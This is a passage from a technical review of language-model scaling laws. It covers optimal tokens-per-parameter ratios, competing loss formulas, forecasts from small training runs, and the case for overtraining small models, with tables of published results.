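Almost all of these studies used mostly English text. Tukenov (2026), in *SozKZ*, trained four models of 50 to 587 million parameters on Kazakh, which builds long words from many suffixes. He notes that nobody knows whether the 20-to-1 ratio applies to such languages. His experiment cannot answer this question because he trained every model on the same 9 billion tokens. The ratio fell from 179 tokens per parameter for the smallest model to 15 for the largest, so model size, ratio and compute all changed together. He calls the largest model slightly undertrained, but that assumes the optimal ratio is 20.

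The Kazakh models show a problem with measuring training data in tokens, because the count depends on the tokeniser. Tukenov built a tokeniser for Kazakh alone, which splits the language into a half to a third as many tokens as multilingual tokenisers do. With a multilingual tokeniser, the same text would have come to between 18 and 27 billion tokens, and the largest model's ratio would have been between 31 and 46 instead of 15.

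The tokeniser's effect is much smaller for English. Hu and colleagues measured 4.1 bytes of English per token for MiniCPM's tokenisers and 3.8 for Llama 2's, a difference of less than 10%. Tokenisers therefore explain little of the spread among the English studies, but a ratio measured on English should not be applied to another language without checking how many tokens text in that language takes.

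### Which differences are real

The table shows which studies trained models below one billion parameters on both sides of the optimum. Only those studies located the best ratio by experiment instead of from a fitted curve.

| Study | Best ratio | Counts embeddings | Sizes below 1 billion with runs on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 192 | No | None |
| DeepSeek LLM, main data | 30 falling to 21 | No | About 25 million and up |
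| Porian and colleagues | 11 to 22 | Output layer only | 11 to 550 million |
| *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* | 10 to 12 | Yes | About 300 million and up |
| Li and colleagues | About 20 at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOPs | No | About 250 million and up |
| Tukenov | Assumes 20 | Yes | None |

MiniCPM's optimum of 192 tokens per parameter is the clearest case of a fitting problem. The other measured ratios all lie between about 8 and 30. Differences in how parameters are counted explain part of the remaining spread, especially for models with 100 million parameters or fewer.

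The gap between ratios of 10 to 15 and ratios of 20 to 25 probably reflects a real difference in training recipes. Newer architectures and better-tuned settings may get more out of each token, which would favour larger models trained on less text. This is only an inference, because none of these teams changed one ingredient at a time and remeasured the ratio, as Porian's team did with Kaplan's setup. Data quality is the only ingredient that has been carefully tested, and it made no visible difference.

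Two disagreements remain unexplained. DeepSeek found a steeper exponent on OpenWebText2, and analyses of the same Farseer runs find opposite trends in the optimal ratio as compute grows. Neither matters much to a developer choosing the size of a 100-million-parameter model, because training at 20 tokens per parameter when the true optimum is 11 or 30 raises the loss by less than 0.3%.

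## How loss falls when a small model is trained far past the optimum

A developer who has already chosen a model's size needs to know how much the loss falls with ten or a hundred times as much text, and when more text stops helping. The compute-optimal ratio is of little use once the size is fixed.

### One model with a thousand times the text

The Besiroglu refit predicts a loss of 3.37 nats for a 100-million-parameter model trained at its optimum of about 25 tokens per parameter. Of that, 2.61 nats is the size floor, which more text cannot lower, and the other 0.76 is the data penalty. Each tenfold increase in tokens multiplies the data penalty by 10^−0.3658, or about 0.43.

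The table shows the model across three tenfold increases. The last two columns give the loss and size of the optimal model for the same compute.

| Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss | Gap to the size floor | Loss of the compute-optimal model | Its size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.54 billion | 25 | 3.37 | 0.76 | 3.37 | 100 million |
| 25.4 billion | 254 | 2.94 | 0.33 | 2.85 | 326 million |
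| 254 billion | 2,540 | 2.75 | 0.14 | 2.50 | 1.06 billion |
| 2.54 trillion | 25,400 | 2.67 | 0.06 | 2.27 | 3.45 billion |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.43 nats, the second by 0.19 and the third by 0.08.

At ten times the original compute, the overtrained 100-million-parameter model is only 0.09 nats behind a model more than three times its size, which would need over three times as much compute to run. An optimally split run needs 6.2 times the original compute to match the overtrained model, so the developer wastes 38% of the training compute. When the small model is trained with a hundred times the original compute, an optimal run needs only 17 times to match it, and at a thousand times it needs only 28. A 680-million-parameter model trained on 16 billion tokens uses about 42 times the original compute and reaches 2.61 nats. The 100-million-parameter model would need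 unlimited text to reach that loss, and about 25 trillion tokens to come within 1% of it.

The loss floor is an extrapolation. Hoffmann's original, unrounded coefficients give almost the same losses for the first two rows (3.34 and 2.93) but a floor of 2.48 instead of 2.61. The runs behind the two fits used at most about 500 billion tokens each, so the last row of the table is outside the range of the data.

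### A grid of overtrained small models

Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models to test the overtrained range. They trained models of 11, 79, 154 and 411 million parameters at ratios doubling from 5 to 640 tokens per parameter, on each of three collections of web text, C4 (138 billion tokens), RefinedWeb (600 billion) and RedPajama (1.15 trillion). They also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model at a ratio of 20 and at the highest ratio each collection allowed without repeating data, and a 6.9-billion-parameter model at a ratio of 20.

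To describe the results they rewrote the additive law in terms of compute C and the ratio of tokens to parameters, which they call the token multiplier M. Since C = 6ND and M = D/N, the model size is N = √(C/6M) and the number of tokens is D = √(CM/6). They assumed that the exponents α and β are equal, and substituting gives

L = E + (a × M^η + b × M^−η) × C^−η, where η = α/2.

The first term in the brackets is the size penalty, which grows with M because, at fixed compute, training on more tokens per parameter requires a smaller model. The second is the data penalty, which shrinks as M grows.

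Under the formula, models trained at the same ratio should fall on a straight line with slope −η when loss minus E is plotted against compute on logarithmic axes. Changing the ratio changes only the line's height, so the lines for 20, 80 and 640 tokens per parameter should be parallel. The measured lines were roughly parallel on all three datasets. The lines would be parallel even with unequal exponents, provided M is measured relative to the best ratio at each budget.

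For the models trained on RedPajama, the fit gave E = 1.84, a = 212, b = 367 and η = 0.136. The expression in brackets is 563 at 20 tokens per parameter and 663 at 640. At equal compute, the reducible part of the loss is therefore 18% higher at 640, and a run at that ratio needs about 3.3 times as much compute to match the loss of a run at 20. Under this law the penalty is the same at every scale, so a team can measure it on small models and apply it to large ones.

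As a single model trains for longer, its compute and its ratio of tokens to parameters rise together, so it moves right and onto higher and higher lines instead of staying on one, and its curve flattens towards the floor set by its size. With the RedPajama coefficients, the loss of a 100-million-parameter model falls from about 3.8 nats at 20 tokens per parameter to 3.3 at 640, with a floor near 2.95. These losses are higher than in the Besiroglu refit because the text and vocabulary differ, but the drop is similar, about 0.5 nats compared with 0.6 in the refit.

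### The forecast for 900 billion tokens

The main test was the forecast for a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion RedPajama tokens, or 640 per parameter. Training it took about 300 times the compute of the runs used to make the forecast. The team fitted the law's four constants to only five runs, the four small models at 20 tokens per parameter and the 11-million-parameter model at 320. These runs took about 100 hours on one A100 GPU, and the 411-million-parameter run used more than four-fifths of their compute.

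The prediction was within 0.7% of the measured loss on held-out C4 text, and it was equally close for the 6.9-billion-parameter model at a ratio of 20. Under the fitted law, raising the ratio from 20 to 640 lowers the loss of the 1.4-billion-parameter model by about 0.25 nats. An error of 0.7% is less than 0.02 nats, so the forecast accounted for most of the gain from overtraining.

The prediction was much less accurate on other test text. When Gadre and colleagues measured the same run on held-out text from RedPajama, the error was 15.4%, and the model did better than predicted. They suspect that a model trained on 900 billion tokens has often seen near-copies of the test passages. Predictions for models trained on English text from C4 also had large errors on computer code, but not on German, where the worst error was 7.6%.

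The way the team chose and tuned the runs also has weaknesses. The team picked the four sizes after training 435 small models, all at 20 tokens per parameter, and did no further tuning at other ratios. It also dropped the runs between 5.2 × 10^16 and 5.2 × 10^17 FLOPs, which had lower loss than the trend predicted, probably because their batch sizes gave them more weight updates than neighbouring runs. At a ratio of 20, that range corresponds to models of about 21 to 66 million parameters, so a developer with a 50-million-parameter model cannot assume that the law fits.

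The fixed settings probably explain why runs at 5 tokens per parameter fell off the trend. The 411-million-parameter model had a warm-up of 2,000 steps with about a million tokens in each, but its whole training lasted only about 1,960 steps, so the learning rate never reached its peak. The 79-million-parameter model had the same problem, with 377 steps and a warm-up of 400. At 640 tokens per parameter the warm-up is a negligible share of training, but other settings may be wrong. Nobody checked whether the batch size and learning rate that suit a ratio of 20 also suit 640. If they do not, better-tuned long runs would have a lower loss, and the real penalty for overtraining would be less than 18%.

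The fitted law is also a poor guide to the best ratio. Solving it for the optimum gives 3.4 tokens per parameter for C4, 7.4 for RedPajama and 5.9 for RefinedWeb. Yet the runs at 5 were clearly too short, and those at 10, 20, 40 and 80 all came close to the lowest loss for their compute. Gadre and colleagues attribute the error to the fit, which used no run below 20. The only run above 20 is also weak evidence, because its 11-million-parameter model has a width of 96 and separate input and output tables for about 50,000 tokens, so nearly 90% of its parameters are embeddings. With so little variation in the ratio, the size and data penalties are hard to separate, but a formula can get each one wrong and still predict their sum accurately.

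### Why the additive law misses at the overtrained edge

Under an additive law, doubling the text lowers the loss by the same number of nats for a 100-million-parameter model as for a 10-billion-parameter one. Videau and colleagues at Meta checked this against the Farseer runs without assuming any formula. They fitted small patches of the loss surface and estimated how the benefit of more text changes with model size. They found that it changed everywhere on the grid, and that larger models mostly gained more from extra text.

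An additive law fitted to such data gives all model sizes the same intermediate gain from extra text, although small models gain little and large ones gain a lot. It therefore predicts too low a loss for small models trained on a lot of text and for large models trained on very little, and too high a loss where size and text are both large. The errors are small in the middle of the grid and reach several percent in the corners.

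The Skaling law, L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E, corrects this with one extra constant, k. When k is below 1, a given cut in the data term, B/D^β, lowers loss less if the sum in the brackets is large. In a small model the size term, A/N^α, keeps that sum large however much text the model is trained on, so extra text helps less than it would in a large model.

The additive law and the Skaling law predict different gains from long training. The published coefficients for the Meta team's own runs allow a rough comparison for their smallest model, which has 134 million parameters. Going from 32 billion to 316 billion tokens lowers the loss by about 0.2 nats under the additive law and by about 0.1 under the Skaling law. Unlimited further text would lower it by another 0.2 nats under the additive law, but by less than 0.05 under the Skaling law. If the Skaling law is right, a small model gets close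 to its lowest possible loss after fewer tokens than the additive law predicts.

The team compared the laws on two sets of runs. The Farseer set has 404 runs across 25 model sizes, trained on between 1 billion and 512 billion tokens. The SK-Grid set has 134 runs on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics, with between 316 million and 316 billion tokens. SK-Grid is the better test for small models, because 101 of the 125 runs that the appendix lists by size are below one billion parameters. The team trained the smallest model at every length, from about 2 to 2,400 tokens per parameter.

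For each set, the team fitted the laws to part of the runs and predicted the rest. The table gives the average error in percent.

| Runs predicted | Farseer, additive | Farseer, Skaling | SK-Grid, additive | SK-Grid, Skaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the fitted range | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Larger models | 1.48 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| More text | 1.98 | 0.88 | 1.44 | 0.58 |
| Larger models and more text | 2.46 | 2.31 | 5.17 | 0.70 |

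The row for more text is the closest to overtraining, and its error falls by more than half on both sets. In a separate test, the team fitted the laws to Farseer runs that used little compute and predicted 112 runs that used more. For runs at 56 to 158 tokens per parameter, the error fell from 1.94% to 0.42%. The additive law did worst at ratios of 10 to 40, where its error was 3.47%, so its large errors are not limited to extreme ratios.

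Some of the additive law's failure comes from how the team fitted it. The irreducible loss E is hard to estimate because other constants can shift to make up for a wrong value. The team also fitted the law to differences between pairs of runs, so that E cancels out. On the largest Farseer runs, this cut the additive law's error from 2.46% to 0.79%, lower than the Skaling law's error with either method.

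Another test used only the low-compute edges of each grid, meaning the smallest models at many training lengths and the shortest runs at many model sizes. On Farseer this takes about a tenth of the compute. The Skaling law kept most of its accuracy, while the additive law's error on the largest SK-Grid runs rose to 14.6%, compared with 1.15% for Skaling. That gap seems to overstate Skaling's advantage, because the additive fit's A was 10,000, the highest value the fitting routine allowed, and the limit may have prevented a better fit.

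The improvement also depends on which runs are fitted. Across the main fits k was 0.31 to 0.45, but on the recovered Hoffmann runs it was 0.77, much nearer to the additive value of 1, and the two laws were about equally accurate. On those runs, Skaling's error was slightly lower for runs with more text (0.51% compared with 0.63%) and slightly higher for larger models (1.28% compared with 1.16%). Videau and colleagues suggest that this partly reflects Hoffmann's training settings, since a poorly tuned grid can hide the interaction between size and text.

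The losses calculated above for a 100-million-parameter model are therefore reasonable for a model trained the way Hoffmann's team trained theirs. If the settings are tuned for every run, the first tenfold increase in training text probably lowers the loss by about as much as the table shows, but the second and third may well lower it by less.

Neither law establishes the loss floor, E. On the Farseer runs, switching from the additive to the Skaling law cuts the fitted E from 0.45 bits per character to 0.03. The team does not conclude that loss can fall almost to zero, because changes in the constant k can offset changes in E in the fit, and no run was long or large enough for the loss to level off.

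### What the coupling does to the best ratio

Under the Skaling law, the best ratio falls as compute grows on Farseer, where the fitted α is below β, and rises on SK-Grid, where it is above β. The evidence for the fall is stronger because it also appears in the slopes of the measured losses, whereas the rise comes from the fitted formula alone. Two ways of estimating the slopes on Farseer gave exponents of −0.14 and −0.15, compared with −0.11 from the Skaling fit.

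The ratios differ as much as the trends. With the rounded coefficients for SK-Grid, the formula gives about 24 tokens per parameter for a 100-million-parameter model, almost the same as the refit of Hoffmann's data, and about 38 at 10^21 FLOPs. On the Farseer runs, it gives roughly 170 at the lowest budget and 80 at the highest. Li and colleagues, who produced the Farseer runs, got about 20 between 10^20 and 10^21 FLOPs from their own law.

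A gap this large is hard to reconcile, and rounding explains only part of it. The Meta team itself treats Farseer runs at 10 to 40 tokens per parameter as near-optimal when it groups them, which does not fit an optimum of 80 or more. The effect on predicted loss is small, though. At about 6 × 10^20 FLOPs, the Skaling fit to Farseer puts the optimum at about 95 tokens per parameter, and training at 20 with the same compute raises the predicted loss by 1.5%.

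The two laws diverge further when extrapolated. At 2 × 10^25 FLOPs, the additive fit to Farseer gives an optimum of about 380 tokens per parameter, while the Skaling law and the slope estimates give 20 to 40. That scale is irrelevant for models under one billion parameters, but the gap shows how much a recommended ratio can depend on the formula.

### A ceiling on the loss and a term for repeated text

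An additive law also fails when there is very little training. For a 10-million-parameter model trained on one million tokens, the Besiroglu refit predicts a loss of about 17 nats. A model that guesses uniformly among Hoffmann's 32,000 tokens has a loss of only ln 32,000, or 10.4. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, propose a formula with that ceiling built in:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ.

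L₀ is the loss of uniform guessing. T is the total number of tokens seen in training and D is the number of distinct tokens, so the formula treats repeated text differently from new text. When h is small, h/(1 + h) is nearly equal to h. If there is also plenty of distinct text, the third term vanishes, leaving the additive law.

As h grows, the fraction h/(1 + h) levels off towards 1. Like a Skaling exponent below 1, this reduces the benefit of extra text for a model with a large size penalty. Two teams therefore reached the same kind of correction, one starting from the slopes of the loss surface and the other from the limit of no training.

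The third term of h matters when a developer trains a small model for so long that the text runs out. Repeating the text increases T and shrinks the second term, but the third depends only on model size and the number of distinct tokens, so it sets a higher floor on loss than model size alone would. The third term also grows with N, so a small model can benefit from more repeats than a large one. The formula describes the lowest loss reached during training, so it does not model the later rise in loss when a model overfits.

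Bryant and Liu refitted their formula and several others to five published sets of language-model runs, including those of Hoffmann, Gadre and Porian. They held out the tenth of the runs that used the most compute, or those trained on the most text, and their formula had the lowest typical error on every set. On the Gadre runs, the additive law's typical error for the tenth that used the most compute was about 3.7%. That is about five times the 0.7% error of the 900-billion-token forecast, so luck may partly explain that forecast's accuracy. The comparison isn't exact, because the fitting methods and the runs used for fitting differ.

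### What small runs can forecast about large ones

Extrapolation from models below 100 million parameters has a poor reputation. Lourie and colleagues fitted their law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one of 268 million. The amount of tuning mattered most, and it had to be extensive. Tuning the settings separately for each combination of size and text also halved the squared error on the test model, and letting the learning rate decay cut it by 98%.

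They also tested why small models are so hard to tune by drawing settings at random and counting how many came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss. Only 7.9% did for a 4-million-parameter model, compared with 28.1% for one of 134 million. A small search may therefore miss the good settings for the smallest models, which would give the fitted law the wrong slope. A larger search is feasible at this size because each 4-million-parameter run took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

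The way the team counted parameters had little effect on the law's loss forecasts. Six counts, with or without the embeddings, the output layer and the compute used by attention, all produced a usable law. The count strongly affects the best ratio, though, because the ratio depends on how the law divides the loss between model size and amount of training text, while a forecast uses only the total.

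Lourie and colleagues warn that small errors compound when researchers use a scaling law to extrapolate the loss. They recommend using small models mainly to compare designs, and give the example of where to place a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing through the network in a steady range. In their experiments, placing these layers before each block's main operations became the better choice as models grew.

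Delphi is the strongest published case for forecasting the loss itself. It comes from Marin, an open research project that is hosted by the nonprofit-style lab Open Athena and publishes its code, data and training logs. The suite has 88 runs, which Mlodozeniec and Frei count as 81 small ones, spread over seven compute budgets from 3.3 × 10^18 to 3.6 × 10^20 FLOPs, and seven large ones held back for testing. If the best ratio is about 24 tokens per parameter, the optimal models at the small budgets have about 150 million to 1.6 billion parameters, so roughly half the range is below one billion.

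Marin published its forecast of the final loss before the largest run, which trained a 25-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens with about 10^23 FLOPs. The actual loss came within 0.2% of the forecast, which was based on runs that used 300 times less compute, according to Marin's description of one of the small models, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*. The training recipe sets the learning rate by formula from the model's shape and the length of the run, and uses an optimiser that keeps the overall size of each weight matrix constant. These rules replace a separate hyperparameter search at each size.

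*Meta Models* (2026) later used the suite to compare forecasting methods on the seven large runs. Marin's forecast was off by 0.018 nats on average, and an additive law fitted to the 81 small runs was off by 0.149. The best method, a general-purpose statistical model that learned to correct the additive law's errors, was off by 0.009. This suggests that small runs contain enough information for an accurate forecast, but that the additive law doesn't capture all of it.

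A small error in predicted loss can still mean a large error in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Under the Besiroglu refit, a model trained with 10^23 FLOPs has a loss of about 2.03 nats, of which 0.21 is reducible. Lowering the loss by 1% from there takes about 1.7 times the compute, and lowering it by 0.2% takes 11% more compute. This is why Mlodozeniec and Frei, who used Delphi as one of their four datasets, could find equally good fits whose forecasts of the compute needed for a given loss differed at least 14-fold.

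Marin has also published forecasts for mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token. Hall (2026) reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that one with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, finished within 1% of its forecast. In August 2026 Marin began training another, with 535 billion parameters, on 18 trillion tokens, and published a forecast for it too (Open Athena, *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*, 2026).

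These results support forecasts for large models trained near the optimum. They are weaker evidence about overtraining, because the Delphi recipe targets compute-optimal runs. Marin notes that an overtrained smaller model may be preferable when it will serve many users. For overtraining, the best direct evidence is still the 900-billion-token run, which tested a single forecast, with one good result on C4 text and one poor result on RedPajama.

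Benchmark scores are harder to forecast than loss. Gadre and colleagues related the average error on 17 tasks to the loss with a simple exponential formula. They predicted the average error of the 6.9-billion-parameter RedPajama model to within 0.05%, and that of the heavily overtrained 1.4-billion-parameter model to within 3.6%. These predictions took ten times as much compute as the loss forecast, because fitting the formula required a 1.4-billion-parameter run. Without that run, the prediction error for the larger model rose from 0.05% to 10.6%. Predictions for single tasks were often far off, with errors between 2% and 82%.

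Marin also forecasts benchmark scores in two steps. It uses compute to predict a smooth measure, such as the probability the model gives to the right answer, and then uses that measure to predict accuracy. It needs the smooth measure because accuracy stays near chance below about 10^21 FLOPs, which is more than any compute-optimal model under one billion parameters uses. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) applied the same method to the Delphi runs and found that small errors in predicted loss produced large errors in predicted accuracy. The method's second step also needs results from models that already exceed the accuracy being predicted, which a laboratory training the strongest model yet does not have.

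## Overtraining small models on purpose

Companies that release small language models routinely train them on hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter, knowing that this is far above the compute-optimal ratio. If long training brings a small model to the same loss as a larger one, and people use it enough, the savings from running the smaller model exceed the cost of the extra training. In *SmolLM2*, a paper on a family of small models from Hugging Face, Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) give this reason, along with better performance, for training well past the Hoffmann ratio.

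### Adding use to the budget

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned the argument into a calculation. Where Hoffmann's team fixed the compute and looked for the lowest loss, Sardana's team, at Databricks MosaicML, fixed the loss and looked for the lowest total compute, counting both training and use. At about 6N operations per training token and 2N per token in use, the total is

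6 × N × D + 2 × N × D_inf,

where D_inf is the number of tokens the model will read and write over its lifetime. The team had to solve for the best N and D numerically, but the solution satisfies a simple condition:

αA/N^α = (βB/D^β) × (1 + D_inf/3D).

If the model is never used after training, the last bracket equals 1 and this is the ordinary compute-optimal condition. The fraction D_inf/3D is the compute used to run the model divided by the compute used to train it. If these two amounts of compute are equal, the size penalty at the optimum is about twice the data penalty, so the best model is smaller and trained on more text than the ordinary condition would give.

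One of the paper's examples is a model with one billion parameters. Under Hoffmann's law, with slightly less rounded exponents, the compute-optimal amount of training data for this model is 27.4 billion tokens, which gives a loss of 2.53 nats. Suppose the model will process 50 billion tokens in use, or about 175 million requests of 285 tokens, the average length in a large set of real chats. Training takes 1.64 × 10^20 FLOPs and use takes 1.0 × 10^20. A model with 633 million parameters reaches the same loss after training on 46.8 billion tokens. It needs slightly more compute to train but over a third less to run, which reduces the total by 9%. It is trained on 74 tokens per parameter, compared with 27 for the larger model.

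The saving is much larger in dollars, because a chip that generates text one token at a time is idle most of the time. Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips run at 50% of their peak speed in training and at 1% when generating text. The one-billion-parameter model then costs $3,770 over its lifetime, nearly nine-tenths of which is for generating text. The cheapest model of the same quality has 327 million parameters, trains on 152 billion tokens (465 per parameter) and costs $1,890.

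These figures use Hoffmann's original coefficients, but the Besiroglu refit changes them only a little. Under the refit, the 633-million-parameter model still matches the larger one to within 0.01 nats. The 327-million-parameter model has a loss 0.02 nats higher than the larger model's. It would need about 220 billion training tokens to match it, and would still use about 40% less compute.

The table applies the same method, with the refit, to a smaller target model. Each model must match the loss of a 100-million-parameter model trained at its optimum of 25 tokens per parameter.

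| Tokens processed in use | Best model size | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Total compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 million | 2.5 billion | 25 | 0 |
| 10 billion | 55 million | 5.4 billion | 97 | 18% |
| 100 billion | 33 million | 17 billion | 520 | 54% |
| 1 trillion | 23 million | 71 billion | 3,100 | 72% |

High ratios of training tokens to parameters become optimal for small models even with fairly little use. The shift depends on how the number of inference tokens, D_inf, compares with the number of training tokens, and a small model's optimum needs few training tokens. A 70-billion-parameter model would need to process trillions of tokens in use before its best size changed much.

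The method assumes that developers can estimate demand before training, that two models with the same loss attract the same demand, and that the developer pays to run the model. The last assumption fails when a model runs on a customer's phone, because it uses the customer's battery. Memory and speed usually fix the size of such a model, so the developer only has to decide how much further training is worthwhile.

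### Training at up to 10,000 tokens per parameter

The lower rows of the table are extrapolations, so Sardana and colleagues trained models at ratios like these to see whether the loss kept falling. They did 47 runs on web text and code without repeating any data, and 31 of the runs used models with fewer than one billion parameters.

| Parameters | Runs | Tokens per parameter | Tokens in the longest run |
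|---|---|---|---|
| 151 million | 12 | 10 to 10,000 | 1.5 trillion |
| 367 million | 10 | 10 to 1,000 | 367 billion |
| 749 million | 9 | 10 to 500 | 375 billion |
| 1.26 billion | 8 | 10 to 250 | 315 billion |
| 2.46 billion | 7 | 10 to 500 | 1.2 trillion |
| 6.05 billion | 1 | 20 | 121 billion |

Loss fell with every increase in tokens per parameter, up to 10,000 for the smallest model. Average accuracy across about 30 tasks, adjusted for guessing, rose too. A given drop in loss raised accuracy more when loss was already low. In a plot of loss against compute, with runs grouped by ratio, the lines for 20 to 500 tokens per parameter were nearly parallel, as in the experiments of Gadre and colleagues.

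The team was partly testing a 2023 suggestion by the researcher Harm de Vries that a model below about 30% of the compute-optimal size can never match the compute-optimal model, however much text it sees. They saw no plateau and concluded that they had no evidence for such a limit, but a curve that has not flattened yet does not rule one out. By the refit, no model below about 160 million parameters can match the one-billion-parameter model in the example above.

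The results at the two ends of the range are less reliable. The learning-rate warm-up lasted three tokens per parameter, which is 30% of a run at 10 tokens per parameter, so the shortest runs probably did worse than they should have. Each model size also had a single learning rate for all run lengths. The run at 10,000 tokens per parameter used a batch six times larger than the other runs of that model because of problems with computing resources.

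The runs also showed that a scaling law fitted at ordinary ratios overestimates the gains from long training. Sardana's team fitted the additive law four times, each time adding runs with higher ratios. The last column below gives each fit's prediction for the 151-million-parameter model when its ratio goes from 100 to 10,000. These values are rough because they are calculated from the published coefficients, which have only two decimals.

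| Runs used in the fit | β | E | Predicted fall in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 tokens per parameter | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Up to 250 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Up to 500 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| All 47 runs | 0.24 | 1.45 | 0.34 |

The fit to runs at ordinary ratios overstates the gain by about two-thirds. Runs that stop at 100 tokens per parameter don't show the loss curve levelling off, so the fit can have a very low E and a data penalty that keeps shrinking slowly forever.

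The team also applies this warning to Hoffmann's law, because almost all of Hoffmann's runs had at most about 100 tokens per parameter. The case against that law is weaker, since Hoffmann's smallest models were trained on more tokens per parameter than that, and the original coefficients predict a fall of 0.39 nats, only slightly more than the fit to all 47 runs predicts.

None of the four fits matched the long runs of the 151-million-parameter model well. Sardana and colleagues concluded that the additive law is not flexible enough to describe both small and large models, a flaw that Videau and colleagues later corrected by linking size and data. The lifetime calculation therefore probably overstates the best ratios for heavily used models, such as the 3,100 in the last row of the earlier table.

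### Repeated attempts at the same question

In Sardana's calculation, the model answers each request once. Many systems now run a model several times on the same problem and keep a correct answer if there is one. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) argues that this practice favours small, heavily overtrained models even more.

Their measure of success is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, then

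pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Stanford gives every model the same inference compute, C_inf, so a model of size N gets k = C_inf/2N attempts. With a budget of 2 × 10^9 FLOPs per token, a one-billion-parameter model gets one attempt and a 37-million-parameter model gets 27. A model that is right 5% of the time on a single attempt has a 75% chance of being right at least once in 27 attempts.

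They add one term to the additive law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ.

L is now the average negative logarithm of pass@k. Since k equals C_inf/2N, the new term grows with the size of the model. For a fixed training budget, the best model satisfies

αA/N^α = βB/D^β + γG/k^γ.

As in Sardana's condition, something extra on the right-hand side pushes the best size down and the best number of training tokens up.

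The team also fitted a second formula that predicts accuracy directly. It has to account for differences between questions, because using the average accuracy overestimates the benefit of repeated attempts. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering each question correctly in half of a test and no chance in the other half. Its average accuracy is 10%, for which the pass@k formula gives 65% over ten attempts. The true figure is 45%, because more attempts don't help with the impossible half. The second formula therefore describes p as a distribution over questions, whose shape depends on the loss.

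Roberts and colleagues used 106 models to test both formulas, 85 that Porian's team had trained and 21 overtrained ones that they added. The models have between 5 and 901 million parameters and were trained on about 50 million to 120 billion tokens. Roberts and colleagues evaluated them on four public benchmarks and on four sets of 1,000 simple questions that they generated with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. When fitted only to the 85 older models, the first formula predicted the new models' results with an average error of 2.8%, and the second with an error of 8.4%. Both formulas predicted somewhat better results than the new models achieved.

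The next table compares the best overtrained model on each task with the model considered optimal by the usual standard, which ignores repeated attempts. Every model took 2.56 × 10^19 FLOPs to train and had the same inference budget.

| Task | Overtrained model | Pass@k | Standard model | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of arithmetic | 37 million | 57.9% | 901 million | 18.4% |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 37 million | 49.9% | 455 million | 27.3% |
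| Simple knowledge | 84 million | 14.6% | 901 million | 5.8% |
| Everyday cause and effect | 37 million | 8.1% | 901 million | 1.4% |
| Spatial reasoning | 37 million | 6.0% | 901 million | 1.1% |
| Science facts (OpenBookQA) | 37 million | 1.4% | 901 million | 0.3% |
| Science exams (SciQ) | 37 million | 1.2% | 611 million | 0.22% |
| School science (ARC-Easy) | 149 million | 0.14% | 611 million | 0.07% |

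The training budget and model sizes imply that the 37-million-parameter model was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter, the 84-million one on about 600 and the 149-million one on about 190. The standard models were trained on 5 to 21 tokens per parameter.

The small model did better on every task, but success rates of around 1% are too low to be useful. The rates are low because the team measured how likely each model was to produce the exact reference answer, which is much harder than picking one of four options.

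The more serious limit is that pass@k counts a success whenever one attempt is correct, even if the user can't tell which one. A programmer can run 27 candidate programs through tests, but a person who receives 27 different answers to a factual question is not much better off than before. The budget also leaves out the work of checking, which grows with every extra attempt.

The runs used for the fits also had the untuned settings from Porian's experiments, which hurt small models most in short runs. Some of the apparent gains from long training may therefore have been possible at lower ratios with better tuning.

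The advantage persisted after fine-tuning on three of the benchmarks. After fine-tuning on SciQ questions, a 149-million-parameter model scored 56.1%, compared with 29.0% for the 901-million-parameter standard model. When the team trained only on the answers, the gap narrowed, with scores of 66.8% and 57.6%. The best ratios were lower after fine-tuning than before, which fits separate evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

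### How far released models go

In their appendix, Roberts and colleagues put Llama 2 7B at about 290 times the recommended ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter. But the model saw about 290 tokens per parameter, or about 14 times the recommended ratio. Likewise, Gemma 7B, at 857 tokens per parameter, is at 43 times the recommended ratio, not 857, and Gemma 2 9B is at 44 times.

Released models below one billion parameters have gone much further. The table counts all parameters, including embeddings.

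| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million | 300 billion | 21,400 |
| Pythia | 31 million | 300 billion | 9,700 |
| Pythia | 70 million | 300 billion | 4,300 |
| Pythia | 160 million | 300 billion | 1,900 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 300 billion | 730 |
| SmolLM (2024) | 135 million | 600 billion | 4,400 |
| SmolLM (2024) | 360 million | 600 billion | 1,700 |
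| SmolLM2 | 135 million | 2 trillion | 14,800 |
| SmolLM2 | 360 million | 4 trillion | 11,100 |

The ratios in *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) are high because every model was trained on the same 300 billion tokens, a total chosen to match GPT-3. Excluding embeddings, the 70-million-parameter model has only 18.9 million parameters, which gives a ratio of about 15,900 tokens per parameter.

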